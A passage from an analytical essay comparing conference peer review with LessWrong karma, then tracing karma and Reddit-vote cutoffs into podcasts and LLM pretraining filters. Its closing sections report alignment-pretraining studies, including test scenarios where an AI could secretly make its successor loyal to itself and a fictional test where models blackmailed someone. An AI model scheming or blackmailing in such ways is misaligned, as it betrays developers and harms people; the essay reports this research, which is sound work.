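If votes were independent, averaging many of them could make up for the low reliability of each one. Suppose two reviewers' scores for the same papers have a correlation of 0.3, which is close to what the committee results imply, while two casual readers' votes have a correlation of only 0.05. The average of 40 votes would then be about as reliable as the average of five reviews. A popular post can easily get 40 votes, so a forum could in principle match a committee, but herding and the influence of the author's name mean that fewer of those votes carry separate information.

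The NeurIPS results also make the correlation between karma and review votes look less poor. The two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.59 across strong and weak papers. If scores followed a bell curve, that would fall to about 0.3 among the quarter of papers that one committee scored highest. The correlation of about 0.4 between karma and votes in LessWrong's 2018 review also covers only a selected group, the finalists. On this measure, voters were about as consistent as expert committees. But the review voters could see a post's karma, and many had presumably contributed to it, whereas neither committee knew the other's scores.

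### Whether review scores predicted citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can still be wrong. If two committees both chose the papers with the longest reference lists, they would agree perfectly but choose badly. To find out whether reviewers had recognized important work, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count about seven years later. They used the logarithm so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate.

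| Papers | Score | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 (not significant) |
| 414 accepted | Likely impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Reviewer's confidence in the review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

They conclude that reviewers identified weak papers well but strong ones poorly. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They suggest that reviewers' confidence predicted citations best because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which are also easier for other researchers to use.

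The contrast between accepted and rejected papers may be smaller than it looks. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range lowers their correlation, as it does in the annual review. If the relationship were the same for all submissions, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The accepted papers' correlation was 0.05, with a margin of error that extends to about 0.15, so the narrower range could explain most of the difference. The search also found only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and papers that changed titles or were never published may have been different.

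Citations are an imperfect test of merit too, since a paper in a prominent venue gets more readers. A better rejected paper could have gone on to a better conference and gained some of its citations that way. This problem would be worse in a study of karma and later links to LessWrong posts, because karma itself makes a post more visible to people who might link to it.

Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistency, because when committees make different mistakes, no type of paper always loses. Researchers can submit a rejected paper to another conference, and at least 427 of the papers rejected in 2014 later appeared elsewhere. An alignment post that fails on LessWrong has fewer alternative venues, and much the same voters will judge it if the author tries again there.

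### How the two systems compare

| | Conference review, as at NeurIPS in 2021 | Voting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Usually three or four reviewers, plus an area chair | Anyone who chooses to vote, from nobody to hundreds of people |
| Expertise | Area chairs recommend reviewers for each paper | Voters choose their own posts, and their karma determines their weight |
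| Independence | Separate reports first, then discussion | Voters see the running total |
| Speed | Four months from submission to decision | Minutes for the first votes |
| Reasons | Every reviewer writes a report | Voters need not give any |
| Later correction | Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere | Readers can vote and comment at any time, and the annual review asks them again |

For a little-known author, the most important difference is probably that a conference assigns people to read each paper, while a forum post may get no expert readers. In 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors could respond. Conference reviewers can be careless or unlucky in their judgments, but a rejected author at least knows that somebody was supposed to read the paper.

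Forum posts that attract attention get more public discussion than papers submitted to NeurIPS. *AGI Ruin* has hundreds of comments, while a NeurIPS submission gets a few reviews and a short discussion with the reviewers. By default, the conference publishes reviews only for the papers it accepts.

### From a forum to a journal

The Alignment Forum's founders preferred a forum to a journal in 2018 because they expected faster and more comprehensive peer review. In 2026, another group of alignment researchers decided that the field needed a journal and proposed the Alignment Journal. They praised online forums for their speed but said that feedback there is very uneven, and that work often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular.

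The organizers gave no figures for this, but it fits LessWrong's 2022 review, where more than half of the posts with enough votes to advance got no written review. The founders' prediction was partly right, since a forum is much faster than a conference and its best-known posts get more comprehensive criticism than most papers. But popularity largely decides which posts get that criticism.

The journal will pay its reviewers so that less popular papers also get a careful reading. The proposed pay was roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible schedule, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if submitted a week early. An excellent review submitted two weeks early would earn $1,500, including $300 for a "reviewer abstract".

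A reviewer's abstract is one reviewer's public account of a paper, usually one to three paragraphs long, which appears beside the authors' own abstract. It should cover the paper's strengths, weaknesses, relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. The organizers were unhappy that journals spend so much expert time on reviews and then publish only the decision to accept. In a trial at their 2025 conference, reviewers were told to describe specific faults instead of calling something weak. One reviewer warned readers that a paper's theorems relied on strong assumptions but also explained who would find it rewarding, a mixed opinion that a karma score can't convey.

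Some of the journal's other rules affect reviewers' independence. The organizers plan to show reviewers an AI-written report only after they submit their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions. But authors must post a preprint under their own names, so reviewers can easily find out who wrote a paper. Knowing this changed reviewers' verdicts in the experiments that hid authors' names. Researchers can also volunteer to review a particular paper, as forum readers choose what to read, although editors decide whom to accept.

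The journal will not replace the forums for much of what people publish there. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* says the journal will decline surveys without deep synthesis and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The journal is also unlikely to review work on AI governance for now. *Death With Dignity* would almost certainly not qualify, nor would many other posts whose standing depends most on votes.

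In September 2026, the journal began inviting submissions of selected papers. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone. The journal has eight senior editors and funding for its first year, and its home page lists papers under review. It is too new for anyone to know whether its paid reviewers will agree more often than NeurIPS reviewers do. The editors could find out by sending some papers to two separate panels, which would cost about $3,000 extra per paper if reviewer payments match the organizers' estimate.

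### A consistency experiment for a forum

LessWrong could combine MusicLab's parallel worlds with the NeurIPS design:

1. For each new post, the site randomly assigns every reader to one of two groups. A fresh split for each post, as at NeurIPS in 2021, prevents the users with the heaviest votes from always ending up on the same side.
2. For a week, each group has its own votes, comments and ranking for the post.
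3. For a random half of posts, nobody sees any votes or comments, and the site places the post at random.
4. After a week, the site combines the votes and comments, and researchers compare the two groups' rankings. They leave out the author's automatic upvote, which would otherwise raise the score equally in both groups.

The third step measures how much the groups would differ by chance alone, as MusicLab's independent group did. Suppose the test includes 400 posts with visible votes and 400 with hidden votes. For each set, researchers count how many of one group's top 40 posts are also in the other group's top 40. Groups that voted at random would share about four. If the groups share 28 when votes are hidden but only 20 when they are visible, herding, comments and ranking together have made the winners less predictable. At four posts a day, the test would take about 200 days. The result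 would still be rough, since an overlap of 20 out of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Anything that raises a post's score in both groups would hide the role of luck. A post linked in a popular newsletter may succeed in both groups, even though the link was itself luck. During a post's first week, moderators would have to avoid curating it, and the recommendation engine would have to exclude it. Authors could also distort the result by spending more time in the friendlier comment thread. For 50 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, authors responded to reviewers only on the copy with the higher average score.

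The test would also inconvenience readers, because each discussion would have only half the usual participants for a week and people would repeat points that the other group had already made. LessWrong could limit this by including only some posts in the test.

Researchers have run the two parts of this design separately. The NeurIPS committees judged technical work in independent groups, without a public vote. MusicLab's parallel groups judged songs and could see how popular each one was. A forum test would show how far technical readers depart from independent judgment when there is a public vote.

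LessWrong can't get the same answer by dividing the voters on old posts into random halves. The halves would probably agree closely, because everyone saw the same score, comments and position on the page. Huang tried this kind of split with ICLR data, dividing each paper's reviewers into two pairs. The pairs disagreed almost exactly as often as his model predicted, although the same model had overestimated agreement between the separate NeurIPS committees. Both pairs had taken part in the same discussion, so comparing them couldn't show how much it had changed their scores.

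## Karma thresholds in podcasts and training data

On LessWrong, a post with 29 points ranks just below a post of the same age with 31. People who reuse posts elsewhere often set a cutoff, and a cutoff of 30 would exclude the first post entirely. Podcast producers have used LessWrong karma this way, and developers of language models have used Reddit votes similarly. This raises the question of whether forum karma also affects what AI systems learn.

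### Podcasts and digests

LessWrong tried out computer-read audio versions of its posts with TYPE III AUDIO, a narration company. According to the *Announcement*, every new post had an audio player on its page during the trial, but the podcast feeds carried only some posts. One feed included all posts with more than 30 karma. The other included posts with more than 125 karma and any that moderators had curated.

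A feed with the lower cutoff is now called "LessWrong (30+ Karma)". The podcast directory page Pod Engine's *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* lists 4,685 episodes between February 2024 and 12 October 2026, or nearly five a day. Authors published about 13 posts a day in 2024, so at that rate the feed would have included a little over a third of them. The share has probably fallen since, because the site's output has grown. The audience's size is unclear, since Pod Engine shows 56 million YouTube views but only three listener ratings.

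Cost doesn't fully explain the cutoff. The narrators estimated about $1 per hour of audio with their usual voice and $10 with a better one, and an hour covers about 9,000 words. If the average post has 3,000 words, narrating everything from 2024 would have cost about $1,600 with the usual voice. The narrators didn't cover the whole archive because they expected most of the recordings to get very few listeners. A feed with 13 episodes a day would also be hard to follow.

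Some users wanted posts to be eligible for narration by means other than karma. One pointed out that many good posts have less than 100 karma, including many of the site's early essays. Another suggested narrating old posts on request, which would let a single listener override the cutoff. The cutoff matters most to people who rely on audio, such as a commenter with declining eyesight who listens to much of their reading.

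Episodes can also appear soon after a post is published. In early April 2026, the seven latest episodes in LessWrong's feed all came from posts published in the previous two or three days, so only early voters had decided that those posts qualified. Waiting longer would give a more reliable score but miss much of the interest. In a discussion under *Announcing EA Forum Podcast*, a member of the EA Forum's team said that most engagement with a post happens in its first few days.

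A recording may also preserve mistakes that the author has since corrected. A recording made in the first week after Turner published his post on reward, for example, would have kept the wording he later corrected. One user worried about people listening to an essay whose author had later added a note withdrawing it. The narrators could already redo a recording on request, and they planned to detect major edits automatically.

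The Nonlinear Library, an older narration project, also used what the EA Forum's team called "a fairly low karma threshold". Digests written by people can be more flexible. The EA Forum's weekly email recommends posts with high karma or active discussion, but also posts that could use more input. For about eight months, a researcher wrote weekly summaries of the top posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong. One reader found them very helpful but had rarely come across them, because the summaries seldom got enough upvotes to stay on the main page.

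### A post at 31 and a post at 29

If two similar posts each get 26 points from readers, their authors' karma can determine which one gets an episode. An author with 500 karma adds 5 points through the automatic upvote, which brings the first post to 31. An author with 100 karma adds only 3, which leaves the second post at 29 and without an episode. One more normal upvote from a user with 1,000 karma would have brought the second post to 31 as well.

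Luck alone could produce the same result. If both posts would average 30 points from independent one-point votes, their scores would differ by at least two points about 85% of the time. About half the time, only one would pass the cutoff.

The effect on readership could be much larger than the difference in karma. In an invented example, if 600 people read each post on the site and 300 more listen to the episode, the first post has a 50% larger audience with only 7% more karma. If 2% of those listeners then visit the site and upvote the post, its score rises to 37. The other 294 may remember and repeat the argument without affecting the post's karma. Nobody seems to have measured the real effect of an episode.

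The 30-point cutoff could be used to measure the effect of a podcast episode on a post's later reception. If the narrators checked every post exactly 24 hours after publication, posts with 31 points at that moment would be about as good, on average, as posts with 29, so a later gap in comments or links would be mostly due to the episode. But if the narrators add posts whenever they pass 30, the comparison fails, because the posts above the cutoff include all those that later reach 300.

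### Reddit votes as a filter for training data

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, from a huge collection of documents. In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the documents for GPT-2:

1. Someone posted a link on Reddit.
2. Other users voted on the post.
3. If the post had at least 3 karma, OpenAI collected the text of the linked page.
4. The text became part of WebText, the collection on which OpenAI trained the model.

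OpenWebText2, a later public dataset, followed the same idea.

A few votes could decide whether a page passed. In the experiment with planted Reddit votes, the median post had 2 points, so one more upvote would have brought many posts to the cutoff. Reddit users also often vote on posts without opening them, so the rule may have selected pages partly for their titles.

These errors matter less to a developer than to an author. A developer collecting millions of pages only needs a rule that selects better text on average, and requiring a few upvotes probably removes a lot of spam. But an author whose page misses the cutoff by a point is still excluded, however well the rule works on average.

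### A filter that learned from votes

Votes can also influence the selection of pages that nobody has voted on. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started with 240 trillion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). After removing obvious junk and duplicates, they built a quality filter:

1. They took questions from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and paired each with its highest-scoring answer. The question had to have a score of at least 0, the answer at least 5, and the page at least three comments.
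2. They combined these pairs with examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-generated instructions and answers, to make 200,000 examples of good text.
3. For contrast, they took 200,000 random documents from the web.
4. They trained fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words and pairs of words, to tell the two sets apart.
5. The program then gave every web document a probability of belonging to the first set, and they kept the top 10%.

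A page about enzymes might therefore get through because its wording resembles popular explanations on Reddit, even if nobody linked to it there. The program doesn't use the page's own score, so it would give a LessWrong post the same probability whether the post had 3 karma or 300.

Li and colleagues tested the filter by training models with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They scored the models on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

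| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

The mixture with highly voted explanations did best, but the comparison doesn't show that votes were the reason. That mixture also had a question-and-answer format, and half of it was AI-generated. Researchers could isolate the effect of votes by training one filter on the highest-scoring answers and another on low-scoring answers to the same questions. The OpenWebText2 result doesn't test the 3-karma rule either, because Li and colleagues used that dataset to train a filter, not to train the model directly.

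Other researchers have continued to use this filter. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second filter trained partly on text that a language model rated as educational. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes the first filter as a strong and efficient method.

However, the filter can be badly wrong about individual documents. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) built a classifier in the same way, and it gave some clear, informative texts a 0% probability of being good and some nonsensical ones 100%. Filtering may also matter less than developers have assumed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested whether models can learn from text that common filters remove, and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient". If that holds for the largest models, developers could keep much more of the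 web, and votes would have less influence on what models are trained on.

### What is known about forum text in training sets

Developers disclose little about their training data. Li and colleagues pointed out that even companies that release their models, such as the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, describe the data only in broad terms.

Publications from Google DeepMind and OpenAI confirm, but only in general terms, that models are trained on discussions of AI risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that pretraining data includes a significant amount of speculation that AI will be hard to align. It suggests filtering out this speculation as one option, though this could make models worse at helping with alignment research. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) similarly describes AI agents as learning from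 internet text that includes discussions of AI safety.

No leading developer appears to have published how much text from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum its models trained on. There appears to be no public record of any developer using the forums' karma to choose training data. Both sites are public, so web crawlers may well have collected their posts, but a developer could have used all, some or none of them. The use of Reddit votes elsewhere doesn't show which.

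Researchers could answer part of this question with DataComp-LM, because Li and colleagues released both the original web text and the filtered version. They could look for forum posts in each and check whether the posts kept by the filter had more karma than the rest. The web text dates from before 2023, so it could include *AGI Ruin* and *Simulators* but no posts from 2023 or later.

If a developer did use a karma cutoff, it could keep both sides of one debate and only one side of another. A cutoff of 30 would keep both *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply. It would keep Turner's post on reward but drop the post arguing the opposite.

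### Whether writing about AI changes how models behave

If models learn what to expect of AI from their training text, many stories and arguments about dangerous AI in that text could make them behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from DataComp-LM, a dataset selected partly using Reddit votes.

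The researchers trained the first version on the ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove documents about AI, including science fiction about evil machines. The removed documents made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus AI-written documents that made up about 1% of the total. For one version, these documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and for the other, AI systems facing similar choices and behaving well.

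The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The AI-written documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks, so the textbook scenarios tested whether the models applied what they had learned to situations the documents didn't cover.

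| What the model read | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary data without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary data plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary data plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. Those about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices by only 6 points on the article scenarios and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would make the harmful choice 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary data was close to chance.

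The benefit survived further training to make the models helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary data. But after the same further training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They trained each version only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

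OpenAI tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on as many about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this step. All three were then trained in reasoning but not in safety. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On most tests of realistic conversations, the first two did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly.

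Anthropic had better results with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on AI-written texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI characters who live up to them. Training on a large set of these documents cut the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. The researchers think that when safety training didn't cover a situation, Claude had fallen back on expectations from pretraining, probably learned partly from science fiction.

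The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy trained on text about well-behaved AI also did better than the copy trained on text about badly behaved AI. Anthropic's documents explained an AI's values at length, and such explanations may carry over to new situations better than examples of good choices do.

### From forum votes to model behaviour

These experiments show that documents about AI can change a model's behaviour, at least in some tests. They don't show that forum votes have this effect, because the researchers added AI-written documents to the training data and filtered out text about AI from across the web. Nobody varied the amount of forum text or selected it by karma.

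The first experiment also used much more text than a forum produces. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens to the training data of each of two models. If the average LessWrong post has 3,000 words, a year of posts at the 2024 rate comes to about 19 million tokens, so the added text equals nearly 300 years of posts. However, smaller amounts can work when added late in training. Adding only 500 million tokens at the end brought most of the benefit, and Anthropic found a significant improvement with 14 million tokens of stories. Both teams used documents written for the purpose, though, so forum posts might not work as well.

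A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same amount of forum text, one on high-karma posts and the other on randomly chosen posts. If both copies then behaved alike, filtering by karma would matter little. Tice and colleagues have released their models, and their late-stage training used only 1 billion tokens, so the test would cost far less than training new models from scratch.

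Posts have already influenced training in a simpler way, because researchers read them. Tice and colleagues say that essays by Turner, Janus and two other writers heavily influenced their interest in the subject and parts of their experiment. Janus's essay dates from 2022 and is probably *Simulators*, which had this influence despite its fall in the annual review.

A low score didn't prevent a similar idea from being used either. In January 2024, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley argued for training models on examples of aligned AI, in a post listed with 37 points on LessWrong's *Alignment Pretraining* tag page. A later post about Tice and colleagues' paper got 207 points. In May 2026, in *Claude is Now Alignment-Pretrained*, RogerDearnaley celebrated that Anthropic had adopted the approach, which he had repeatedly recommended on both forums. There is no evidence that Anthropic got the idea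 from him.
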